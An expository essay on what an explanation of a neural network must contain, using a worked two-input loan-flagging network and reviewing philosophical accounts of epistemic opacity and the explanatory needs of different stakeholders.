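# What an explanation of an AI system must contain for its processing from input to output to be known

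## How a trained network turns an input into an output

Most AI systems now in wide use are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program that uses a series of arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a loan application or a sentence, into an output, such as a risk score or the next word. An engineer with a copy of the program can print every number at every step. Users, developers and people subject to the network's decisions still ask why it gave a particular output, and philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed different accounts of what a good answer must contain.

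### Units, layers and parameters

A network is built from units, which Jurafsky and Martin (2024) define as small calculations in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook. A unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function may be the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, written max(0, z), where z is the sum. The function's output is the unit's activation.

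Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, although engineers can inspect them.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. After training, they stay the same for every input, while the activations change from one input to the next. The set of values the computation holds at any moment of a run is its state. Each step of arithmetic is a state transition, which replaces one set of values with the next.

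### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a bank keeps two records of whether a loan applicant has defaulted before. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant declares an earlier default and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the credit bureau lists one and 0 if not. A network with two hidden units computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), then outputs y = h1 − 2·h2. When y is 1, the bank has a clerk check the file.

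This network has nine parameters: four weights of 1 into the hidden layer, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. A run passes through four states. The input state is the pair (x1, x2). A weighted sum turns it into the sum state (z1, z2), the ReLU turns that into the hidden state (h1, h2), and another weighted sum gives the output state y. The network has only four possible inputs, so a small table can show its whole behaviour.

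| Input (x1, x2) | Sums (z1, z2) | Hidden activations (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The ReLU changes only one number, the −1 in the top row, which it turns into 0. Without it, the formula would reduce to 2 − x1 − x2 and give 2 for a file with no default in either record. Jurafsky and Martin show that any number of stacked layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer.

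A single unit with a yes-or-no output cannot flag only the files with exactly one default, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Such a unit gives 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. It passes the file with no defaults only if b is zero or less. It flags both files with a single default only if w1 + b and w2 + b are both above zero, which makes their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, above zero too. Subtracting b from that sum cannot lower it, because b is zero or less, so w1 + w2 + b is also above zero. The unit therefore also flags the file with two defaults, which it should pass.

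The table includes every number, but a person could check every row without knowing what the network does. The network flags files whose two records disagree, either because the applicant declared a default that the bureau does not list or because the bureau lists one that the applicant did not declare. The bottom row shows that an applicant with a default in both records is not flagged. A clerk who saw only a few flagged files might well conclude that the network picks out people with a past default, since every flagged file contains one. To describe the network correctly, a person needs to see more than one row and know what x1 and x2 stand for.

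The network can also be described at a level between the arithmetic and "flags files whose records disagree". The first hidden unit counts the records that show a default, the second is 1 only when both records do, and the output is the count, minus two if both do. This description explains how the network determines whether the records disagree.

Jurafsky and Martin point out, for the same arithmetic, that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the hidden state (1, 0). Every later value in the network is therefore the same for an applicant who volunteered an unlisted default and one who kept quiet about a listed default, though a loan officer would probably care about the difference.

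That is true of this network but not of every network that does the task. Another network could compute h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. Its outputs are also 0, 1, 1, 0, but its hidden state keeps the two kinds of disagreement separate until the final addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that two models can match on every input and output while computing in radically different ways. A person with a complete list of inputs and outputs could not tell which of the two loan networks the bank was running.

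### Where the numbers come from

A person chose the weights in the loan network. Jurafsky and Martin take the same weights from an earlier textbook and note that they simply stipulated them, whereas an automatic procedure finds the weights in real networks.

Training starts with the network's parameters, its weights and biases, set to small random numbers. The developer supplies examples with known correct outputs, such as old files that a clerk has marked "check" or "pass". The program runs an example through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct one. The backpropagation algorithm then works back from the loss through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over many examples.

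As an example of one such step, suppose the weight from h2 to the output is −1 when it should be −2. A file with a default in both records then gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the correct output is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to an output weight is the error times the activation that the weight multiplies. The error here is 1, so the slope is 2 for the weight on h1 and 1 for the weight on h2. With a step size of 0.1 and the other parameters held fixed, the weights change from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1. The output for this file drops from 1 to 0.5, which is closer to 0, but the output for a file with a single default drops from the correct 1 to 0.8. Training on later examples adjusts the weights further, until the loss is low over the examples as a whole.

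Nobody decides that a weight should be −2, or what the second hidden unit should be for. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, a philosophical study of explanation in machine learning, Zednik (2019) writes that developers choose the type of system, the learning algorithm and the data, but do not normally choose the final values of the parameters. Zednik adds that developers can look those values up, yet are often the first to call for an explanation, either to show that a system does what it should or to fix it when it does not.

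Barez and colleagues note that artificial networks are an unusual object of study because researchers can observe and alter their internal states far more readily than those of a brain. Access to these states is therefore not the obstacle to explaining how a network processes its input.

### How a language model produces one token

The models behind chat assistants are also neural networks, and most use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "Thanks for all the", where the model has to calculate how likely each token, including "fish", is to come next.

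The program first replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers that it looks up in a table of parameters, and in the simplest design adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It calculates a score for how well each token so far matches the current one, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and sums further vectors computed from those tokens, each weighted by its token's share. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" may draw mostly on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could mean either. A feedforward network, made of units like those in the loan example, then processes each token's vector separately.

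Each layer adds its results to each token's vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at any point is therefore the original vector plus the results of all earlier layers, a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the program uses the final token's vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs through the layers again to produce the next token. When the program draws at random, the parameters and the text determine the probabilities but not which token is drawn.

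*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the sizes of two models. The smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 43 layers, 284 billion parameters, and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The feedforward part of each layer consists of 257 small networks, or "experts". One expert processes every token, and the program selects six of the other 256 for each token, so the model uses about 13 billion parameters per token. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token.

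The loan network had two hidden activations. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 2,048, and seven experts are active in each of the 43 layers, so a single token involves 616,448 hidden activations, not counting those in the attention steps.

Outsiders can run this model on their own machines. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering study, reports about 89 tokens a second for a single user on a server with four accelerator cards. The study also notes that the model stores each weight of the selectable experts in four bits, which can hold only sixteen different values. The individual numbers are simple, but a person reading one parameter a second without stopping would need about 9,000 years to read all of them, and some 410 years to read those used to process one token.

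A reader could list every possible input to the loan network and look for the pattern, but this approach also becomes infeasible at this size. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, to take a round figure, allows 10^50 different texts of ten tokens, and people routinely give these models inputs of many thousands of tokens.

### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

Zednik distinguishes two lines of research on this difficulty. In post hoc explanation, researchers try to work out how an already trained system behaves. Other researchers change how the system is built so that it does not become hard to understand.

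A readable design is easy to write for the loan task. A programmer can write one line of code that sends a file to a clerk if the two records differ, and will know what the line means before it runs. Nobody knows how to write such a line for translating a poem or recognising a face. Part of the appeal of machine learning, as Zednik notes, is that it often finds subtle solutions that people would have been unlikely to find. Making the design readable for tasks like these means restricting what training can produce.

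One restriction forces the processing through a layer whose units stand for concepts that people have named in advance. In the loan case, a unit might have to stand for "the records disagree". According to Barez and colleagues, such models lose accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Newer versions recover the accuracy by also letting unnamed information through the layer, but this makes them somewhat less readable.

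Training can also restrict the number of connections. In work described by Barez and colleagues, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training step, set the rest to zero, and tightened the limit as training went on. With fewer than one weight in a hundred left, each unit took input from far fewer others, and the circuits (the sets of connected parts behind particular behaviours) were much smaller. Removing weights also made the models worse at their task, though larger models lost less performance for the same readability. The method uses substantially more computing power than ordinary training, and it is hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses hundreds of times that many parameters for each token.

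Most explanations of the largest systems are currently post hoc. A sparse network would also need an explanation, because someone still has to work out what its remaining parts do together, as a reader of the nine loan parameters had to.

Suppose the loan network flags an applicant's file because the bureau lists a default that the applicant did not declare. An accurate account could give the applicant the network's nine parameters or the sequence (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0), 1. It could also say that the network flags files whose records disagree, that it would have flagged a default the applicant declared but the bureau missed, and that its hidden state does not distinguish the two cases. Philosophers call a system opaque to a person who lacks the knowledge that matters for explaining its output, but this definition does not specify which facts about the process a person needs in order to know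 how the output arose.

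## Conceptual analysis: which elements of a computation must be known

Philosophers first took up this problem for computer simulations, programs that trace how a system such as the climate changes over time. Much of the later work, including work on neural networks, starts from two definitions in Humphreys's (2009) *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

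Ordinary opacity can end when someone learns how a system works. The loan network, which flags files whose two records disagree, is opaque to a clerk who has never seen its workings, but may no longer be after an hour with an engineer. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to people because no person or group could examine and justify so many computations. The barrier is practical, since people have limited time and mental capacity. The opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a formula that solved a simulation's equations directly.

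Humphreys says little about what makes an element relevant, adding only in a footnote that relevance will depend on the kind of process. Readers of a mathematical proof may disagree over whether a step is part of the justification or so trivial that the proof could do without it. Philosophers have also long disagreed over whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it to know that its display is accurate.

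For machine learning, Zednik takes an element to be a step from input to output or a momentary state transition. An element is relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. An engineer might explain the loan network's output of 0 for a file with two defaults by citing the hidden state (2, 1), since 2 − 2·1 = 0. Elements can also be physical structures in the hardware, or even reasons. Zednik regards explanations in any of these terms as legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. He doubts that parameter values are usually the right elements to cite. Networks often form representations of abstract properties that correspond to no single parameter, and these representations explain more of the behaviour than individual weights do.

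Taken literally, the condition implies that nothing is opaque, because if only elements a person already knows can be relevant to that person, nobody ever fails to know a relevant element. Zednik presumably means elements that the person could cite after learning of them. This reading makes the definition usable, but it still depends on the word "explain", which Zednik deliberately leaves ambiguous.

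### How finely to divide a process

The same run can be divided into one step or billions, and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses this to pose a dilemma for Humphreys. A climate simulation can be treated as a single computation that solves some equations, divided into a step for each variable at each moment, or divided further into a step for every addition. Coarse steps are plainly relevant, but they are few and their results appear in the output, so a scientist can know them and the simulation is not opaque. Single additions are too numerous for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. If they are not, a scientist who does not know them is missing nothing relevant.

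The loan network performs fourteen operations on each file: six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons with zero. For the file (0, 1), one of the multiplications is 1 × 0, which nobody would mention when explaining the flag. But the dilemma leaves out steps of intermediate size, such as a hidden unit's count of the defaults, which are also relevant. Climate scientists know the intermediate steps of their simulations because they chose them, but nobody chose those of a trained network, and they may be very hard to find. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to Humphreys's claim about simulations than to the same claim about trained networks.

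Beisbart also objects that "knowing" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what goes in and comes out, or whether its result is correct. Defining relevance by what a person wants to find out does not help, since a process would then be transparent to anyone who took no interest in it. Zednik avoids this problem by tying relevance to a person's role rather than their curiosity.

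### Whether checking every step is enough

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat a computation as an argument for its result, so the elements that must be known are the steps of the justification. A person can fail to know these steps either because the program generates and discards them too fast for anyone to access, or because the person has them all but cannot check, or "survey", them.

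A justification is surveyable if it has a finite length and someone can check it in a finite time. Any program that eventually stops would pass that test, so what counts as too long has to depend on the person doing the checking. What that person already knows also affects how large a single step can be. Someone who knows how a half-adder works (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) may take its result as one justified step. To a programmer who understands all the hardware this well, a short machine-code program that prints "hello world" is not opaque.

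In Beisbart's restatement of the proposal, a computation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. The idea comes from a debate over the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. This criterion avoids the dilemma, because a long computation remains too long to check however one divides it up. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that the responsible person must be able to survey the steps "in a timely manner", so a check that would take a team of engineers a year is no use to a clerk who has to decide today.

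It is less clear what such a check would establish about a trained network. For a simulation, as Beisbart points out, it shows only that the outcome follows from the starting conditions and the equations the scientists meant to solve. For the loan network, it shows that these weights turn (0, 1) into 1. If the weight on the second hidden unit were −1 instead of −2, the network would wrongly flag files with two defaults, but all fourteen of its operations would still pass the check. Climate scientists can compare their program with the equations, but the developers of a trained network have no equations of that kind, so a step-by-step check tests little besides the machine's arithmetic.

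Beisbart's main objection is a thought experiment about a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may know that a variable v is above 1 at one step, and that at the previous step v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. But she still may not know that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, and she may not be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

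The claim about reasons is open to doubt. Someone who checks that 2 − 2·1 = 0 has seen which values produced the 0, and Susan has done the same for every step. But she may not know the general pattern, for example that any value of v above 0.8 would have had the same effect. Her trouble saying what would have happened in a different run is more serious. A complete record covers only the run that took place, so to answer she would have to either do a new calculation or understand how the parts work together.

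### Knowing why and understanding why

What Susan lacks, in Beisbart's view, is understanding, and for an account of it Beisbart turns to the philosopher Hills (2016). Let p be a fact and q its explanation. Hills lists six abilities that a person needs to understand why p:

- to follow someone else's explanation of p;
- to explain p in their own words;
- to conclude p from q;
- to conclude a slightly different p* from a slightly different q*;
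- to give the explanation q when told p;
- to give the explanation q* when told p*.

Four of these come easily to anyone who has learned the explanation. The two that involve p* and q* are much harder because they require reasoning about cases nobody has explained to them. Suppose the loan network flags a file because the bureau lists a default that the applicant did not declare. A clerk who understands this can say that the network would have passed the file if the applicant had declared the default. If the clerk is told instead that the network passed a file, they can say that the application and the bureau record must both list a default or both list none.

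An explanation of a simulation's outcome can describe any of three layers. The physical layer consists of wires and electrons, which obey the laws of circuits. The computational layer consists of the additions and multiplications that the algorithm prescribes. The representational layer consists of states of the simulated system, such as the temperature of an ocean. At each layer, the explanation derives the final state from an initial state and a set of laws or rules.

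People cannot know the physical or the computational explanation of a large simulation, because both contain too much detail. Beisbart argues that they can know the representational explanation, which consists of the model's initial state, the equations that govern how it changes, and the fact that the program solves those equations closely enough. Scientists know the initial state and the equations because they supplied them. To support the claim that the program solves the equations closely enough, they test it on problems whose solutions they already know.

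Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office that combines models of the atmosphere and ocean. It predicted an average sea level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why it gave this figure, in the sense of knowing the starting conditions and equations and having good reason to trust the program. But the same scientist would find it extremely hard to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. Beisbart concludes that it is fairly easy to know why the model gave this result but not to understand why. He defines opacity as how difficult it is for average scientists who have just built and applied a method to both know and understand why it gave its results.

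The scientist's explanation in this example shows rather little knowledge. It gives the source of the figure but not what made it 0.44 metres, and the scientist could have offered the same explanation if HadCM3 had predicted 0.32 metres from the same start. Most people who ask why a bank flagged their file want to know what made the difference, so Hills's two harder abilities are the better test of an explanation.

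### When nobody wrote the model down

Beisbart says the account also applies to machine learning, but leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation. The two differ most in their representational explanation. Climate scientists write equations for air and water before the program runs, whereas a network's developers let training determine its rule.

The developers therefore have only one of the three parts of the explanation, the initial state, which is the input. They have no equations for how the network's states change in terms of defaults and records, or of words and facts. Without such equations, they can test whether the program's outputs are right on examples, but not whether it solves the equations correctly. A person could know why a simulation gave its result only at the layer these equations describe, and for a trained network that layer is unknown until somebody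 discovers it. The loan network's layer, the counting of defaults, is known because a person chose the network's weights.

Questions about what would have happened under different conditions are, in one way, easier to answer for a neural network than for a simulation. Beisbart acknowledges that scientists could rerun a simulation with different settings, but argues that this usually takes too much computing time. A low-resolution version of the climate model HadCM3 takes about four hours on one type of processor to simulate a month. A user of a language model can change a word in the input and see the new output almost at once.

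Another of Beisbart's replies holds up better. Scientists mostly learn about rough tendencies from repeated runs, and only about changes within the model. A fuller understanding also covers what would happen if part of the mechanism worked differently. In the alternative loan network, the hidden units h1 and h2 each respond to one kind of disagreement. Suppose a fault holds h2 at zero in both networks. The original network then outputs 2 for a file with two defaults, although it should pass that file. The alternative still passes the file, but no longer flags an applicant who failed to declare a listed default. Someone who has only run the networks on the four files cannot predict which of these errors will occur.

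### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel divides the required knowledge into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including its hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

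Creel thinks Humphreys puts too much emphasis on following a process step by step. The computer's speed is irrelevant, since even the simplest calculation is too fast to follow and a programmer can read the logs afterwards. A person with enough time to check every line might still not see how the steps interact or how much each one contributed. Tracing a single path is also too weak a requirement, since an enormous program might have one path that anybody can follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, but following it would not make the rest of the program clearer. A person needs to know how the parts relate, which engineers often show in a diagram of the software.

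Some faults can be discovered only by examining a particular run of a program, including the hardware and data it used. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, corrupting the data even when the algorithm and code are correct. Courts in the United States have used computer-generated scores of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If a score relies on the number of earlier arrests, and the police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the score will reflect that disparity. A defendant could discover this only by learning how the data were produced, not by examining the algorithm or code.

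Creel finds that neural networks usually lack functional transparency. A person with the weights and an input can trace a small network unit by unit and still not know why it classifies an image correctly or what each unit contributed. A diagram of the parts helps little when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous.

Creel allows more into an explanation than Zednik does. Researchers can fit a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single input, and use it to list the symptoms that most influenced a medical diagnosis. Creel counts this list as a gain in functional transparency, while accepting that the original system never builds such a model. Zednik defines a relevant element as a step or state transition in the system itself, so the list contains none, though it may be useful to a doctor and may be right about which symptoms mattered.

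### Input, procedure and output

In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) start from a textbook description of an algorithm as a procedure that turns an input into an output. They call an algorithm opaque to a person who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. In their example, the input of a face-recognition network is opaque to a user who does not know which images the developers trained it on. The procedure is opaque to a user who does not know what happens in the hidden layers, and the output is opaque to a user who knows that two pictures show the same face when the network classifies them as different faces.

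A later paper, *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023), adapts these conditions to trained classifiers and moves the training data from the input to the procedure. A simplified version of its condition on the procedure is ∀x □R(x), which means that for every input x, the person has evidence of a process R that leads from x to its label. The paper's example is a dog detector that checks head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user may have evidence of how the detector handles a photograph of a cat but not of how it would handle one of a wolf, and the procedure is then still opaque to that user. A clerk who has seen only a few flagged loan files is in the same position.

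The condition on the output is harder to defend. Petrolo and colleagues hold that a classifier is opaque to a person who disbelieves its result, for instance when it labels a cat as a dog. But an engineer who knows every part of the faulty loan network whose weight is −1 can explain exactly why it flags a file with two defaults, and disbelieves the flag for that very reason. On this definition, the network would be opaque to the engineer despite this knowledge. Whether an output is right is a separate question from how it arose, and an explanation of how it arose can also show that it is wrong.

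### States that a person can read

Beisbart quotes a later definition, from a 2017 paper by Alvarado and Humphreys, which applies to representations rather than processes. Under this definition, a representation is opaque unless people can scrutinise, interpret and understand both the states it describes and the rules that lead from one state to the next. The definition fits a trained neural network well, since anyone can print the network's states but few people can say what they stand for.

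In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) reports that Humphreys describes the representations in deep networks as implicit, because a reader has to infer what they refer to, and distributed, because their content is spread over many units. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who helps to prepare brain scans for a program can pick out features such as cortical thickness and defend the choice by the standards of the field. A network that builds its own features takes weighted sums over small regions of the image, and it is difficult to tell whether the results correspond to anything a psychiatrist would recognise. Ratti nevertheless rejects Humphreys's pessimism, arguing that scientists keep control over other important parts of the work.

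Readable states and rules may still not be enough. Beisbart's counterexample is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules are easy to learn, but it is very hard to see why a given starting pattern leads to the outcome it does. As in Susan's case, which is less simple, a person can understand each state and each rule without understanding their joint effect over many steps.

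### Opacity beyond a person's limits, and opacity by degrees

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning is not caused by anyone's limitations and does not change with those limitations, so more skill or better working practices would not remove it. Defining opacity by what a person does not know, as Humphreys does, may suggest that the person is always the cause. A process with the kind of opacity Alvarado describes would still meet Humphreys's definition, since everyone would lack some relevant knowledge, so Alvarado disagrees mainly about the cause.

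The loan network provides an example, though not one of Alvarado's. If the bank deletes the inputs and keeps only the hidden states, no auditor, however able, could work out from the state (1, 0) whether the applicant or the bureau had listed the default, because both kinds of disagreement produce that state. The best possible explanation would have to state that the network merges the two cases in this hidden state.

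*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the people whose data a system processes do not know what it does, standard when the analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Müller argues that when opacity is deep, people cannot give informed consent to the use of their data, because nobody can tell them what they are consenting to. Knowing everything a system might do requires much more than knowing how it produced one output.

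San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), argues that opacity varies between people, between processes, and over time for the same person, and that expert knowledge can reduce it. San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys the equation d²θ/dt² + (g/L)·sin θ = 0, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For large swings, physicists use a computer to solve this equation numerically. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and replacing it with θ gives an equation with the exact solution θ(t) = θ₀·cos(√(g/L)·t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. San Pedro regards this solution as fully transparent because a reader can follow every step of it.

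San Pedro objects to this example because the expert's judgement that the approximation is good enough may itself be opaque to others, in which case the opacity has only moved. The simpler formula also fails for large swings, and short descriptions of networks have the same weakness. "Flags files whose records disagree" is exactly right for the four files the bank uses. But if a clerk entered 0.5 in both fields to mark two doubtful records, the sums would be 1 and 0 and the output would be 1, so the network would flag a file whose records agree. The alternative network would output 0. An explanation that replaces the arithmetic with a short rule should therefore state the range of inputs for which the rule holds.

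The accounts would require quite different explanations of why the loan network flagged the file (0, 1), in which the bureau lists a default that the applicant did not declare.

| Account | What the explanation would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Durán and Formanek | All fourteen operations, or larger steps that the reader can already justify |
| Beisbart | The rule about disagreeing records, in enough detail for the reader to work out other cases |
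| Creel | The rule, the job of each hidden unit, and the source of the two records and the machine used for this run |
| Kubyshkina and Petrolo | What x1 and x2 record, how the procedure works, and grounds for accepting the flag |
| Humphreys, later definition | A meaning for each state, such as "one default, not two" for (1, 0), and a readable rule for each transition |
| Alvarado | Any fact that the process puts out of everyone's reach; with the input on file, there is none |
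| San Pedro | Whatever the particular reader does not yet know, which is less for an engineer than for the applicant |

### Whether training belongs in the explanation

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns how a trained network reaches its outputs, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced the network's parameters. It traces learning opacity to three features of complex systems: small differences at the start can have large effects, results feed back into the process, and the effect of a part depends on its surroundings. The paper suggests that progress on learning opacity will probably help with prediction opacity too, because the trained network is a product of learning.

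Large networks are opaque in practice because they have so many parts and connections. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that they are often opaque in principle as well, because they determine part of their own program, and people may not know which parts come from human instructions and which from patterns in the data.

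"In principle" seems too strong here, because a person can find out what a part does without knowing where it came from. If the loan network's nine numbers had come from gradient descent instead of a textbook, every file would still pass through the same states to the same output. The history of the weights is therefore not an element of the run, and a person can know how an output arose without knowing it. That history does help explain other things, such as why the network has this rule rather than another, or whether the rule is likely to hold for unfamiliar files.

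Even people who wrote a model may not know why it succeeds or fails. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examine simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They call these simulations opaque in a sense taken from work on climate models, where modellers do not fully know which features of a model account for its successes and failures. The physicists chose the equations, so they have the representational explanation that Beisbart thinks a person can know, but they still cannot say which part of the model is responsible for an error.

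## Conceptual analysis by role: what different people need to know

A bank teller, a loan applicant and a software engineer may all find the same system opaque, but each lacks different facts about it. Zednik's definition allows for this because it counts an element as relevant to a person if that person could cite it in an explanation. Zednik combines a list of the people around an AI system with a theory of explanation from the study of vision to work out which elements are relevant to whom.

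### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) drew up the list of roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* after discussing many situations in which people use machine learning. In one, a lender uses a system to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The creators are the lender or an outside company that built the system. The operators are the staff who deal with customers, enter the inputs and receive the outputs. Executors make decisions based on those outputs. The applicant is the decision subject, and the data subjects are earlier customers whose records went into the training data. Examiners, such as a financial regulator or an ombudsman, audit or investigate the system.

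When an applicant is refused, Tomsett and colleagues count the senior staff as executors because they set the rule for acting on the system's output, although the clerk who tells the applicant may look like the person who made the decision. One person can also have several roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision subject. For medical advice, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the doctor or the patient was the executor, since the doctor is responsible for the recommendation but the patient chooses the treatment.

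People in these roles can want incompatible things. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may fear that applicants will use this knowledge to game the system. An earlier customer may ask the lender to delete their record, expecting this to end its influence on other people's loans. Deleting the record immediately changes a program that compares each applicant with the most similar past customers, but a neural network's weights stay the same until the developer retrains it. An examiner who investigates an old decision needs the system to respond as it did at the time, which can be difficult if the developer updates it continuously.

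### What, why, how and where

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system does it, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that do it. In Marr's example of a supermarket cash register, the computational level explains that the register adds numbers, and that addition is appropriate because the price of a basket is the sum of the prices of the goods in it.

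Zednik draws four questions from these levels:

- "What" asks for the function f that leads from each input state to an output state.
- "Why" asks whether f matches a regularity f′ among things in the world.
- "How" asks for the states between input and output, and the transitions that connect them.
- "Where" asks which physical components hold those states and carry out those transitions.

For the small loan network, f is the table that gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible files. The regularity f′ concerns whether what an applicant declared conflicts with what the credit bureau lists. The network does what the bank wants because f gives 1 exactly when the two conflict. An answer to "how" would describe what the two hidden units do. The alternative network, which detects each kind of disagreement separately, has the same f and f′, so a person who asks only "what" and "why" does not need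 to know which of the two networks the bank runs.

### Which role asks which question

Zednik's own example is a larger system that calculates a risk value from an applicant's income, date of birth, home address and other details.

| Role | Question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What | That a date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD, and that the risk value is the output to pass on |
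| Executor | Why | That a risk value of 0.794 indicates a fairly high risk |
| Examiner | Why | Whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |
| Decision subject | Why | Which facts, such as a low income, contributed to the refusal |
| Data subject | Why | Which of their personal details the training data contain |
| Creator | How and where | Which internal variables connect the inputs to the output, and which hardware holds them |

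A teller who types the date as DDMMYYYY when the system expects another format will get a meaningless score, even if the system works well. An engineer who has to correct the system needs to know what categories it has formed. Zednik imagines one that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy" and covers an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme, though a bank employee would have noticed nothing unusual. "Where" can matter to other people too. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover the last data that a self-driving car processed, and a customer may want to know which country's law governs the computers that hold their records.

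Executors, examiners, decision subjects and data subjects mostly need facts about the environment, such as people's incomes and how often they repay. Zednik argues that making a system transparent for them means "looking out" at the world rather than "looking inside" the machine. He also appeals to ownership, arguing that personal data belong to the person, while the processes that handle the data belong to the company.

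"Why" can mean several things here. An officer who knows that 0.794 indicates high risk knows what the output means but may not know why this applicant received it. Looking out also requires knowing f well. An examiner who wants to know whether a system penalises a foreign birthplace must find out how the score varies with birthplace across many applicants. The examiner can answer such questions from a table for the small loan network, but not for a large language model. An examiner may have to look inside the system to discover which regularity in the world it follows. Zednik's conclusion also assigns how-questions to examiners.

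### Methods for answering each question

Zednik judged the explanation methods available in 2019 by the questions they could be used to answer. An input heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to the output, which gives a detailed answer to "what" questions. If a risk value looks too high, an operator can first check the inputs that contributed most. A wrongly formatted date of birth is a more likely cause than a misspelt surname. The same map could also show a hacker which small change to an input would most affect the output.

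A heatmap explains why a network gave its output only if the marked parts resemble something people recognise. For a picture of a handwritten 2, the marked pixels look like a 2, which suggests that the network outputs "2" because the picture shows one. Zednik contrasts this with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. The friendly tanks were all photographed on a sunny day and the enemy ones under cloud, so the network sorted the pictures by weather, and a heatmap would probably have marked the clouds.

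Researchers can look for feature detectors to answer "how". These are internal units that respond reliably to a feature, are the only ones so sensitive to it, and significantly affect the output. Zednik's example is *GAN Dissection*, a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of generative adversarial networks, which can produce realistic pictures. In networks that produced pictures of churches, they found units associated with trees. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, without spoiling the rest of the image. They also removed unwanted textures by switching off the units that caused them. Zednik considers this a good answer to "how" because it allows creators to repair the system. It would also answer "where" if specific hardware components held the units.

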